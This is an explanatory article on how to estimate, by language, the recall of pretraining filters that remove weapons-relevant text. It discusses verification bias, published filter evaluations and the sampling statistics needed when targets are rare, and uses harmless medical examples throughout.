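# Measuring how much weapons-relevant text pretraining filters miss in each language, without native-speaking experts

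## What hazard filters do and what recall means

A large language model acquires most of its factual knowledge during pretraining, when developers train it to predict the next word across hundreds of millions of documents, largely from the web. A small part of that text is relevant to weapons, and a model trained on it may be able to help a user build one. Some developers therefore use a hazard filter, an automatic procedure meant to remove weapons-relevant documents before training. A written definition specifies what the filter should remove, and any document that fits it is a target document. Recall is the share of all target documents that the filter removes. It is hard to estimate even in English, and harder in most other languages because very few people can both read the language and judge whether a document matters for biological weapons.

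### Why developers filter

Developers have other ways to keep a model from passing on dangerous knowledge, such as training it to refuse or trying to erase the knowledge afterwards. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic explain that they filtered the training data instead because erasure tends to leave some harmful material behind or damage other abilities. They scored every document in a pretraining corpus for harmful chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content, removed those above a threshold and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, where guessing earns 25%, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. This is a modest effect, a third of the margin over guessing, but performance on tests of general ability did not drop significantly.

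The case for filtering is stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on filtered text, then tried to teach them the missing biology. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of it (a token is a word or a piece of one). They could still use dangerous information that somebody put in the prompt, so filtering is only a partial safeguard.

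A filter can keep hazardous knowledge out of a model only to the extent that it catches hazardous documents. *DETER* (2026), a paper on tamper resistance that uses medicine as a harmless stand-in topic, notes that documents a filter misses stay available for ordinary training, while wrongly removed documents deprive the model of useful text. The paper also reports less resistance to retraining than O'Brien and colleagues do. At the largest scale tested, a filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one on medical text after training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers. Because that retraining was concentrated, the result doesn't measure the effect of missed documents scattered through a huge corpus, but it is a reason to care about even a small number of them.

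### How a two-stage filter works

Modern corpora are too large for a careful look at every document. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on a corpus of 409,935,485 documents, so their filter begins with a blocklist, a list of terms it searches for in each document by plain string matching. Documents with fewer than two blocklist terms stay in the corpus. The rest go to a classifier, a trained model that reads the text and returns a score for how likely the document is to be a target. The filter removes documents that score above a threshold.

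Suppose, as a harmless example, that a filter targets documents about treating heart disease and that its blocklist includes "hypertension", "diastolic" and "beta blocker". A hospital leaflet contains all three terms, so it goes to the classifier, scores high and is removed from the corpus. A cardiologist's obituary that mentions hypertension and beta blockers also goes to the classifier, but it scores low and stays. A forum post explains in everyday words which tablets a doctor prescribed for a bad heart, how many, and what happened when the dose went up. It may teach as much as the leaflet, but it contains no blocklist term, so the classifier never runs on it.

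O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist by having a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 research papers that experts had marked as targets. They kept the 6,178 terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in those papers. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed the blocklist. The classifier matters for the rest because a blocklist is crude. In a later training phase on higher-quality text, the blocklist alone would have removed 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced that to 4.96%.

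The classifier receives only the documents that the blocklist escalates, so it cannot catch a target that the blocklist misses. The filter's recall is therefore the blocklist's recall multiplied by the classifier's recall on the escalated targets. The same effect occurs when lawyers search company files for evidence. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, calculate that a keyword search with 70% recall, followed by a reviewer who recognises 70% of the relevant documents it returns, finds 49% of all the relevant documents. If a blocklist escalates 75% of targets and a classifier removes 80% of those, the filter has 60% recall. A perfect classifier would raise that to only 75%.

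Some filters have a single stage. Chen and colleagues ended up running one small classifier over the whole corpus, after finding that a list of dangerous names added no consistent benefit. For recall, a filter's inner design matters less than its outcome, which is always a split of the corpus into removed and kept documents.

### The definitions, on an invented corpus

A corpus in one language might contain 10,000,000 documents, 2,000 of them targets. A filter removes 5,000 of the documents, including 1,200 targets. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody would know how many targets the corpus contains.

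| | Targets | Other documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1,200 | 3,800 | 5,000 |
| Kept | 800 | 9,994,200 | 9,995,000 |
| Whole corpus | 2,000 | 9,998,000 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is the share of removed documents that are targets. Here it is 1,200 out of 5,000, or 24%. Prevalence is the share of any group of documents that are targets. In the whole corpus it is 2,000 in 10,000,000, or 0.02%. The elusion rate is the prevalence among the kept documents, which here is 800 in 9,995,000, or about 0.008%.

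Recall is removed targets divided by removed plus kept targets:

recall = 1,200 / (1,200 + 800) = 60%

The term "elusion" also comes from legal search. The Sedona Conference (2024), a legal research institute, defines it in a draft glossary and notes that multiplying the elusion rate by the size of the kept pile gives an estimate of how many documents the search missed. That lets one write recall in terms of quantities that a person can estimate by reading samples:

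recall = (removed × precision) / (removed × precision + kept × elusion rate)

An elusion rate should never be the only evidence that a filter works, because targets are so rare that the rate will be tiny whatever the filter does. This filter has an elusion rate of 0.008% but misses 40% of its targets. A filter that removed nothing would have a rate of 0.02%.

All of these figures depend on the written definition. Anthropic has cautioned that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly, and in those cases a definition has to draw a somewhat arbitrary line. Instead of drawing one, O'Brien and colleagues targeted the subject matter of an existing benchmark, which is reasonable for an experiment. But if a developer widens the definition to include, say, background virology, recall changes even though the filter has not, so two recall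 figures are comparable only if they use the same definition.

### Why recall is harder to measure than precision

To estimate precision, a team labels a random sample of the 5,000 removed documents. A sample of 500 will contain about 120 targets, which is plenty for this estimate. Chen and colleagues did this kind of check by reading samples of flagged documents, and found that these matched the material they wanted to remove.

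Recall depends on both the removed pile and the kept pile, so reading only removed documents is not enough to estimate it. A random sample of 500 kept documents would most likely contain no targets, and a usable estimate requires far more labels. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the elusion rate. If the rate were 4 in 100,000 instead of 8, the filter would have missed about 400 targets and its recall would be 75%. At 16 in 100,000, it would have missed about 1,600 and its recall would be 43%. A difference of 12 documents per 100,000 therefore separates a fairly good filter from a poor one, and occasional labelling mistakes alone can produce a difference that large.

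People are bad at estimating recall. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident on 51 topics. They searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. Their precision was 79%, and Grossman and Cormack conclude that searchers often take high precision as a sign of high recall. In a 2009 experiment they also cite, most participants thought they had found just over half of the relevant documents when average recall was 7%. Searchers can easily overestimate recall because the documents they see look relevant.

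An estimate of recall needs labels from a source other than the filter's own classifier. That classifier will find few targets in the text the filter kept, because the filter has already removed the ones it could detect. *DETER* used one classifier both to select the training data and to define part of the evaluation data, and acknowledged the risk that the two share blind spots.

### Why one figure for the whole corpus hides languages

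With English added, the invented corpus has another 100,000 targets, of which the filter removes 90%. It removes 60% of the 2,000 targets in the other language, so overall recall is 91,200 out of 102,000, or 89.4%. Overall recall would be 88.2% if the filter missed every target in the other language and 90.2% if it caught them all. That difference of two percentage points is well within the error of most estimates.

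Real corpora are weighted towards English. In mid-August 2026, English was the language of 49.5% of websites, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, and Spanish was next at 6.0%. Those are counts of websites, and a training corpus can lean much further towards English. O'Brien and colleagues filtered a corpus that was English-language by design, so their work, including their recall measurements, doesn't show how this kind of filter performs in other languages.

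The filter will probably behave differently in other languages. A German version of the heart leaflet would have "Bluthochdruck" for hypertension, "diastolisch" for diastolic and "Betablocker" as one word. None of these match the English strings, so the leaflet would stay in the corpus. Names of drugs, genes and species are often the same across languages, so a text full of them might still get two matches. A classifier trained on English examples might also recognise the German leaflet if its underlying model has learned some German, but in a two-stage filter it runs only on texts the blocklist has already flagged. How much all this lowers recall in a given language can't be inferred from the English result and has to be measured.

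Filtering with trained models has also focused mainly on English, although less than half of internet content is in English, according to *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025). The paper deals with quality filters, which select well-structured and informative text, rather than weapons filters. Messmer et al. trained a separate classifier from scratch for each of 20 languages, and stopped there because the number of available documents drops off quickly beyond the larger languages. Even then, they relied on exam questions and sample conversations that already existed in many languages. Developers of hazard filters have much less existing material of this kind to draw on.

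### Who can label the documents

Measuring recall in one language therefore requires people who can tell which kept documents are targets. Such a labeller, a native expert, must read the language fluently and know enough biosecurity to apply the definition. A fluent reader who doesn't know the biology can tell that a document is about a disease, but will have trouble saying whether it describes routine diagnosis or something the definition covers. A biosecurity specialist who can't read the language has to rely on a translation, which may lose the detail needed to make that judgement.

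*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief published on 7 July by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a scarcity of experts, since each language needs both deep expertise in the risk domain and native fluency. For high-risk domains, it calls fluency "necessary but not sufficient". It recommends that developers combine the two kinds of expertise when designing and grading tests, and it lists increasing the supply of such people as a future task. It also notes obstacles that money alone does not remove. Export-control rules can restrict who may handle the material in which country, and each additional translator or annotation platform is another place from which sensitive text can leak.

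The Forum wrote about evaluations of finished models, in which a tester questions a model and experts grade the answers. It did not address filters on training text, but both tasks need someone to read the language and judge the science. Grading answers is harder in one respect, because the expert must decide whether an answer helps an attacker beyond what the attacker could find anyway, while a labeller of training text only applies a written definition. But the labeller has to read far more to find relevant text. Evaluators write their own questions, so nearly everything that reaches the expert is relevant, whereas a native expert reading at random from the kept pile of the invented corpus would read about 12,500 documents for each target found.

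## What published recall figures measured

Developers who have tested their filters avoided that much reading by building test sets in which documents the filter should catch are common. Recall measured on such a set may not hold for a web corpus, depending on where the documents came from. The best-known tests took theirs from sources quite unlike the web, or from the part of the web that the filter had already flagged.

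### A blocklist that caught 98%

O'Brien and colleagues give the most detailed figures, but only for the blocklist, the first stage of their filter. To test it, they needed documents already identified as targets. The makers of WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark that uses biology questions as a proxy for weapons knowledge, had collected 24,453 research papers on the benchmark's subjects and 66,360 on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues built the blocklist from papers in the first group and held back 2,444 others from that group for the final test.

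They worried that research papers are too narrow a sample, because the same knowledge can turn up on the web in a lecture transcript, a news article or an exam. So they had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite each target paper in those three forms. They also added web documents that a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, had sorted into targets and non-targets. The full test set had 30,330 documents:

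| Kind of document | Targets | Non-targets |
|---|---|---|
| Documents from the benchmark's makers, mostly research papers | 2,444 | 7,483 |
| Rewritten versions | 7,338 | 5,401 |
| Web documents labelled by Llama | 1,027 | 6,637 |
| Total | 10,809 | 19,521 |

O'Brien and colleagues scored the blocklist with and without the web documents. Without them, recall (the share of targets it flagged) was 98.02%, and precision (the share of flagged documents that were targets) was 58.28%. With them, recall was 98.21% and precision was 44.02%. They concluded that the filter probably removes the vast majority of targets.

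Targets make up 43% of the first version of the test set and 36% of the second, but only 0.02% of the invented corpus. This difference doesn't distort recall, which ignores non-targets, but it makes the test-set precision figures useless for predicting precision in the corpus. The blocklist escalated 8.42% of the documents in the English pretraining corpus. If it escalated the same share of 10,000,000 documents and caught 98% of 2,000 targets, it would flag 842,000 documents, of which 1,960 would be targets, a precision of 0.23%. Even on the English web, 44% precision looks too high, because Llama classified only about 11% of the roughly 75,000 escalated web documents it labelled as targets.

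The recall figure has a different weakness because the test papers come from the same collection as the papers that supplied the blocklist's terms. Papers on the same subject tend to share vocabulary, so a list made from one batch should do well on the next. The rewritten versions probably don't change this much, since the model that turned a paper into a lecture was given the paper and most likely kept many of its technical terms. O'Brien and colleagues kept all versions of a paper on the same side of the split between training and test data, but the 9,782 targets in the first version of the test set come from only 2,444 papers.

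So 98% is best read as the blocklist's recall on English text that uses the vocabulary of research papers. The share of a web corpus's targets that fit this description is unknown, and overall recall depends heavily on it. If 30% of the targets resembled papers and the blocklist caught 98% of those but only half of the rest (such as forum posts like the one about heart tablets), its overall recall would be 64%.

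### Verification bias

Nobody wrote the web documents for a benchmark, but O'Brien and colleagues took them all from documents that the blocklist had already escalated. The blocklist therefore could not miss any of them in the test.

On the first version of the test set, the blocklist caught about 9,588 of 9,782 targets and missed 194. Adding 1,027 targets that it was certain to catch gives 10,615 out of 10,809, which is the published 98.21%. The added web documents also lowered precision, because all 6,637 that were not targets count as false alarms. These documents add no information about the blocklist's recall, since this part of the test would have had the same result even if the blocklist missed half of all the targets on the web.

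Medical statisticians call this verification bias. Suppose doctors use an exercise test to screen for narrowed arteries, and send only patients with an abnormal result for an angiogram, an X-ray that shows whether the arteries are narrowed. Every patient with a confirmed diagnosis will have had an abnormal exercise test, so the test will seem to catch every case. The patients it missed never had an angiogram, so they do not appear in the records as cases.

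Suppose that the blocklist escalates 1,500 of the 2,000 targets in the invented corpus, and the classifier removes 1,200 of those. A team that labels only escalated documents will never see the 500 targets that the blocklist missed. It will calculate that the blocklist has 100% recall and the whole filter 80%, when the true figures are 75% and 60%. Labelling more escalated documents will make the wrong figures more precise, but the team can correct them only by labelling some documents that the blocklist did not escalate.

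Verification bias is likely worse in languages the blocklist was not designed for. The German documents that reach the escalated group would be those with the most international drug and gene names. Testing on those documents would make the filter look excellent in German, but would leave out the leaflet containing "Bluthochdruck".

### The missing figures for the second stage

Escalated documents are the right material for measuring one thing, the share of escalated targets that the classifier removes. O'Brien and colleagues had labelled such documents, but for the classifier they report thresholds and the shares of documents removed, not recall or precision. They set the threshold at 0.0105, on a scale from 0 to 1, because this removed about 5% of the text in the later training phase. With a threshold of 0.5, the two-stage filter would have removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

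With a threshold as low as 0.0105, the classifier clears a document only when it is very confident, and O'Brien and colleagues write that they preferred removing too much to missing targets. They also acknowledge that adding a classifier stage reduces false alarms but increases misses. The 98% recall figure describes their "strong" filter, which removes everything the blocklist flags. On the same documents, the two-stage filter's recall must be the same or lower, but the published results are not enough to calculate by how much.

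Their trained models provide some indirect evidence. In one version of the benchmark, the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others, and guessing earns 25%. The unfiltered model scored 36.34%. A model trained on text that had passed only the blocklist scored 24.44%, and one trained on text that had passed through both stages scored 25.74%. The text that the classifier let back in did not teach a model of this size much that the benchmark could detect. This may matter more to a developer than recall. But the result covers only one model size, one amount of training and questions in English, and a larger model might learn more from the same remaining text. The scores also cannot be converted into a percentage of documents caught.

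Languages other than English come up only once in O'Brien and colleagues' results, incidentally. The later training phase included translation exercises, and the filter removed a set of English sentences with their French translations, one of which was about drought monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues call this an obvious false positive and suspect that translation tasks cause such errors because the classifier was trained only on English text. The example is weak evidence that unfamiliar languages distort the classifier's scores, but it doesn't show what the filter misses, because they found it by reading removed documents.

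### Scores on synthetic documents

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they generated some. The harmless documents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary biology and chemistry exam questions. The harmful ones were answers to questions from the WMDP benchmark, written by a "helpful-only" version of the same model, one that does not refuse.

They reported the results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

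F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with a written description of harmful content, had an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples came second, at 0.94. An F1 of 0.96 is consistent with recall anywhere from 92% (if precision were perfect) to 100%, and an F1 of 0.94 with recall as low as 89%. F1 also depends on the mix of documents, because precision does, so the same classifier would score far lower on a corpus where targets are rare.

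Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus, so Chen and colleagues scanned the corpus with the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. The two-step filter did worse than the small model alone, although the F1 scores suggested it would do better. It slightly raised the trained model's performance on weapons-related questions instead of lowering it.

They suggest two tentative explanations. Real pretraining documents may differ so much from the synthetic ones that a high score on synthetic documents means little. Or harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, which would give an advantage to a model that learns from labelled examples. The second explanation depends partly on the first, because the prompt worked well on the synthetic documents. Another factor may be that Sonnet was judging text that a version of Sonnet had written. And if the second step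 reviewed only documents that the small model had flagged, it could clear documents but not flag new ones, so every target it wrongly cleared would have gone back into the training data.

The experiment was an imperfect comparison of the two classifiers, because Sonnet never scanned the corpus on its own. Still, anyone who had chosen a filter by its synthetic score would have chosen the wrong one, even in English and with a test set from a leading developer. Such a test set seems unlikely to give recall on real text to within a few percentage points. Chen and colleagues do not claim that it does, and they state no recall figure for the filter they finally used.

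### Counting tokens instead of documents

All these figures measure recall by document, so a missed two-line forum post counts as much as a missed 300-page manual. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared a filter that removes whole documents with one that removes individual tokens, again using medicine as the stand-in topic.

Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole documents as medical or not. The token labels came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, some of which respond to medical text. A token counted as medical if at least two medical features responded to it strongly, or if it stood next to a medical token and at least one medical feature responded to it at all. The researchers then trained classifiers that need little compute to imitate each set of labels. On web text,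 the document classifier reached an F1 of 0.941 and the token classifier 0.894. These scores aren't comparable because the units and the labels both differ. Both measure agreement with an automatic labeller, since no doctor checked the documents.

The document classifier marked 18% of the documents as medical, and only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Of all the documents, 37% were more than a tenth medical, and only about 23% contained no medical tokens. So at least 19% of all documents were more than a tenth medical but would have stayed in the corpus after document filtering. Some of this spread is noise, because the token classifier disagrees with its own reference labels on about 11% of tokens. But a filter could still reach 100% document recall by finding every medical document, while leaving a lot of medical text in documents about other subjects.

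Recall can be higher or lower when measured by token instead of by document. In the invented corpus, the filter removes 1,200 target documents and misses 800, so its recall by document is 60%. If the removed documents contain 1,000 relevant tokens each and the missed ones 3,000, the filter has caught 33% of the relevant tokens. If the removed documents contain 3,000 each and the missed ones 500, it has caught 90%.

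A filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues built probably misses documents that are short on average. A long document has more chances to include two blocklist terms. Their classifier also reads long documents in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. The filter may therefore miss a smaller share of relevant text than of target documents, but relevant passages scattered through documents that aren't targets add to the text it misses.

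Rathi and Radford found that the text a filter misses matters. After document filtering, their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as unfiltered models trained with a thirtieth of the computation. After token removal, the equivalent was less than a seven-thousandth of the computation. They also flipped some of the token labels at random before filtering. At low error rates, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once the rate was high. So the difference between 98% and 90% recall may matter more than the difference between 60% and 52%. However, errors in a neglected language won't be random, since a blocklist that lacks the German word for hypertension, for example, will miss the same kind of document every time.

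When Rathi and Radford write that token filtering achieves the same recall as document filtering at higher precision, they are comparing trained models. They use "recall" to mean how badly a model predicts medical text, and "precision" to mean how well it still predicts biology. They trained models on data from which they had removed between 3% and 50% of tokens, then plotted recall against precision. This is a good way to compare filters, but it does not give the percentage of medical text that a filter catches.

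Token counting also complicates measuring recall by language, because documents can mix languages. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents in 2019. A few of those documents contained French phrases, and researchers could later get basic French from the model by putting examples in the prompt. A page with an English introduction and three paragraphs of quoted Portuguese would normally count as English, so a Portuguese test would leave out its Portuguese text.

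Documents remain the practical unit for estimating recall. A filter that removes documents makes one decision per document, and a labeller can answer yes or no far faster than they can mark up a text. Anyone who reads a missed document can also note the length and language of the relevant passage with little extra work, so a team can report recall by amount of relevant text as well as by document.

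### Figures for individual languages

None of the three teams reports recall for any language other than English. Chen and colleagues do not discuss languages. O'Brien and colleagues only mention the multilingual nature of internet text as one reason web-scale filtering is difficult.

O'Brien and colleagues also looked at what the large developers had disclosed by August 2025. Several, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. They found that none had given precise details of what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they evaluated the result, so there was no breakdown by language either. Developers have published many system cards since then, and a later one may contain a per-language figure. A reader who finds one should check whether the test documents came from text that the filter had kept.

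Repeating the English test in another language would be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues could test a blocklist on thousands of labelled papers because the papers had already been paid for as part of the WMDP benchmark, whose datasets and questions reportedly cost more than $200,000. A team that spent the same amount on Portuguese or Vietnamese would learn the filter's recall only for papers. To find out what the filter misses on the web in that language, the team would have to read some of the documents it kept.

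## How many documents must be read when targets are rare

The simplest honest way to do that reading is at random. A team draws documents from the kept pile so that each has the same chance of selection, and a native expert labels every one as a target or not. (Real labels contain errors, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with perfect ones.) The share of targets in this sample estimates the elusion rate. A second random sample, from the removed pile, estimates precision. If the team finds *a* targets among *m* removed documents and *b* targets among *n* kept documents, its estimate of recall is

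recall ≈ (removed × a/m) / (removed × a/m + kept × b/n)

In the invented corpus, the filter removed only 5,000 documents, so the team can read all of them and learn that exactly 1,200 are targets. The kept documents are harder to measure because their elusion rate is only 8 per 100,000, so reading 10,000 at random yields 0.8 targets on average. The chance of finding none is (1 − 0.00008)^10,000, or about 45%.

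| Targets found in 10,000 reads | Chance of this result | Estimated missed targets | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 36% | 1,000 | 55% |
| 2 | 14% | 2,000 | 38% |
| 3 or more | 5% | 3,000 or more | 29% or less |

None of these results gives the true recall of 60%, and the average estimate is too high, at 71%. Because recall is a ratio, finding no targets instead of one raises the estimate by 45 points, while finding two instead of one lowers it by only 17. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, calculated a similar bias for a search with a true recall of 25%, where reading 100 documents from each pile gave an average estimate of 31%. He also pointed out that people who evaluate their own searches have an incentive to read less, since a smaller sample is less likely to contain a missed document. If the team in the example read 1,000 documents,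 it would have a 92% chance of estimating perfect recall.

### The rule of three

A sample with no finds doesn't show that recall is 100%, but it does rule out high elusion rates. If the elusion rate is e, the chance of reading n documents and finding nothing is (1 − e)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce such a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

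(1 − e)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is approximately −e, so e ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If you read n documents and find no targets, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* uses a stricter standard, allowing an error 2.5% of the time, which gives about 3.7/n.

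If the team reads 10,000 documents from the kept pile and finds no targets, the upper limit on the target rate is 3 per 10,000. The pile could then hold about 3,000 targets, and recall could be as low as 1,200 / 4,200, or 29%. The team has a 45% chance of getting this result, which would look like perfect recall but support only the claim that recall is at least 29%.

Running the same calculation backwards shows how many documents must be read to support a stronger claim. If recall is at least 90%, the 1,200 removed targets are at least 90% of all targets, so the filter missed at most 133. That is an elusion rate of 1.33 per 100,000, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 225,000 documents to read.

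| Recall to certify | Most targets the filter can have missed | Kept documents to read without a find |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,200 | 25,000 |
| 70% | 514 | 58,000 |
| 80% | 300 | 100,000 |
| 90% | 133 | 225,000 |
| 95% | 63 | 475,000 |

At one minute per document, a native expert would need 3,750 hours, or about two working years, to read 225,000 documents for one language and one version of the filter.

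In general, to certify a recall of R,

reads ≈ 3 × (kept documents / removed targets) × R / (1 − R)

The size of the corpus matters mainly through the ratio of kept documents to removed targets. A low-resource language with a tenth of the text and the same proportion of targets has a tenth as many of both, so it needs almost as much reading. The number of documents to read falls slightly, to just under 200,000, because the sample would then cover about a fifth of the language's documents.

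These figures also assume that the team finds no targets, and a good filter will often fail a test that requires this. A filter with 95% recall that had removed the same 1,200 targets would have missed 63, and a team reading 225,000 documents would find at least one of them about three times in four. A filter would need 97.5% recall to have an even chance of passing. In a similar case, Dimm calculates that with a minimum acceptable recall of 70%, a test that allows no finds is more likely to reject than accept unless recall is above 94%. The team can allow one find and still certify 90% recall, but it must then read about 356,000 documents.

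### Exact intervals

When a sample contains some finds, the same reasoning gives both an upper and a lower limit on the elusion rate. The upper limit is the rate at which a sample would contain that many finds or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which it would contain that many or more only 2.5% of the time. Statisticians call this range the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval. Whatever the true rate is, at least 95% of samples produce an interval that contains it.

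Suppose the team reads 100,000 kept documents and finds the expected eight targets. The exact interval for the elusion rate runs from 3.5 to 15.8 per 100,000, so the filter missed between about 345 and 1,575 targets. Recall is therefore between 43% and 78%, which is too wide a range to distinguish a filter that misses a quarter of the targets from one that misses more than half.

A more familiar shortcut is to take the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. This works badly when finds are rare. With no finds, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval for recall contains only 100%. Webber recalculated results from the 2009 Legal Track of TREC, a series of public evaluations of search methods. For one team with an estimated recall of 78%, the shortcut gave an upper limit of 107%. For another estimate, 86.5%, it gave an interval of 83% to 90%, whereas the method Webber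 recommends gave 62% to 88%.

### Sampling both piles

If the filter had removed 500,000 documents, the team could not read them all and would have to estimate the number of removed targets too. Even in the small example, it might prefer to label only 500 of the 5,000 removed documents. If 120 of the 500 are targets, the exact interval for precision is 20% to 28%, so the filter removed between about 1,000 and 1,400 targets.

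Recall is now a ratio of two uncertain numbers. Combining the worst ends of their intervals, then the best ends, gives a recall of 39% to 80% when the kept sample has eight finds in 100,000. This range is usually wider than necessary, because both estimates are unlikely to be near their worst ends, or their best ends, at the same time. But each interval can miss the true value 5% of the time, so the chance that both intervals contain their true values may be only about 90%.

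Webber tested nine ways of calculating an interval for recall and recommends one that uses simulation. For each pile, the method starts from a weak assumption equivalent to having already seen half a target and half a non-target, then adds the real counts to get a spread of plausible totals. It draws one total from each spread, calculates recall, and repeats this 40,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results, which is roughly 44% to 76% in the example. Across Webber's simulated searches, the method's intervals contained the true recall about 95% of the time on average, though they can do worse in individual cases. He says that anyone who needs a guaranteed minimum should use an exact method, which applies to a developer that wants to claim "at least 90%".

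Most of the labels should go to kept documents. Webber found that a split of 20% to removed documents and 80% to kept documents was reasonably close to the best choice across the searches he simulated. Targets in the invented corpus are much rarer than in his simulations, so the best split is more extreme, with about 1,600 of 100,000 labels going to removed documents. This makes the estimate of precision less accurate. Dimm warns that reviewers may judge borderline documents differently when the two samples have very different proportions of targets, so the team should shuffle the samples together before anyone labels them.

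So many documents must be read more because targets are rare than because of the ratio. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied the equivalent problem for social media platforms, which must report the accuracy of automated moderation under EU law. They built a keyword filter for a set of 1.7 million online comments, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter's recall was 33%, and 4.1% of the comments it left behind were toxic. Estimating that 4.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 2,200 random reads and puts recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. The same relative accuracy on the invented corpus takes 1.2 million reads. Wei and colleagues still thought random sampling could burden platforms too heavily, and proposed using a classifier to direct the reading.

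### Counting only targets

The team can avoid the ratio by sampling from the whole corpus regardless of what the filter did, collecting the targets it finds, and checking how many of them the filter removed. The exact interval then applies directly to recall.

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) gives bounds of this kind for legal reviews, and they also apply to filters. If the sample contains 14 targets and the filter removed all 14, recall is at least 80% with 95% confidence, because a filter with exactly 80% recall would catch all 14 only 4.4% of the time. The same bound holds if the filter misses at most one of 22 targets, or at most five of 50. A good filter is much more likely to pass with the larger samples. One with 95% recall would catch all 14 targets only 49% of the time, but it would catch at least 45 of 50 about 96% of the time.

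Unfortunately, this doesn't reduce the number of documents that must be read. If the 1,200 removed targets were 80% of the total, the corpus would contain 1,500 targets. Finding 14 of them by random sampling would take about 93,000 reads, close to the 100,000 in the earlier calculation. Finding 50 would take more than 300,000.

To estimate recall to within five percentage points, Dimm uses a rule of thumb of 400 randomly sampled targets. At the invented corpus's prevalence of 0.02%, finding that many means reading 2,000,000 documents. A team that already knew the filter had removed exactly 1,200 targets could get the same accuracy by reading about 1.1 million kept documents, which is still impractical.

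### What a passed elusion test proves

Lawyers have argued about this problem for nearly twenty years. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails and hand over the relevant ones, and the other side wants to know what the search missed. *Search and Information Retrieval Science* (Roitblat, 2007) proposed checking a random sample of the rejected documents, using a rule from industrial quality control called "accept on zero", under which the search passes only if the sample contains no relevant documents. Lawyers now call this check an elusion test, although many report the proportion of relevant documents in the sample instead of requiring zero.

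Roitblat thought the test would be more practical than estimating recall. At 98% confidence and a margin of three points, a recall estimate needed 1,508 relevant documents, and the invented corpus has only 2,000 targets. For his test, the searcher chooses a maximum tolerable elusion rate, which determines the sample size. At 98% confidence, a limit of 1% requires reading 390 documents, and a limit of 0.01% requires reading 39,119.

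The test can go wrong if the limit is poorly chosen. In the invented corpus, a limit of 1% would be meaningless because only 0.02% of the documents were targets before any filtering. A filter that removed nothing would pass the 390-document test 92% of the time. A limit of 0.01% is meaningful, because a filter that met it would miss at most 1,000 of the 2,000 targets, for a recall of at least 50%. But the example filter, whose recall is 60%, would pass the test for that limit only about 4% of the time.

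Legal practice uses much smaller samples than 39,119. Sidley, a law firm, summarises a decision in which a court-appointed special master called elusion testing "a standard quality assurance practice" and gave the typical sample as 1,000 to 2,400 documents, based on a 95% confidence level and a 2% margin of error. Hunton, another law firm, describes a case in which the court found an elusion test reasonable and proportionate for checking a keyword search, the legal counterpart of a blocklist. JD Supra, a legal publisher, carries a critique of applying the usual confidence level and margin to every collection regardless of its contents. In the invented corpus, a 2% margin is a hundred times the prevalence of targets. Even if the filter had removed nothing, a 2,400-document sample would contain no targets 62% of the time.

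In a dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL, a sample of 2,397 documents contained two relevant ones, according to a ruling on FindLaw. The exact interval for that elusion rate runs from 0.01% to 0.3%, so the number of missed documents is uncertain by a factor of thirty. The sample still gave the other side two more relevant documents, which may be much of what a court wants from sampling.

The lawyer Ralph Losey and several information scientists argued about this publicly in 2012. Losey had searched a collection of 699,082 documents, then sampled 1,065 of those he had rejected. One was relevant, but not highly relevant. He stopped because his rule was to continue only if the sample contained a highly relevant document. *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (e-Discovery Team, 2012), a post on Losey's blog, quotes the objections and his replies.

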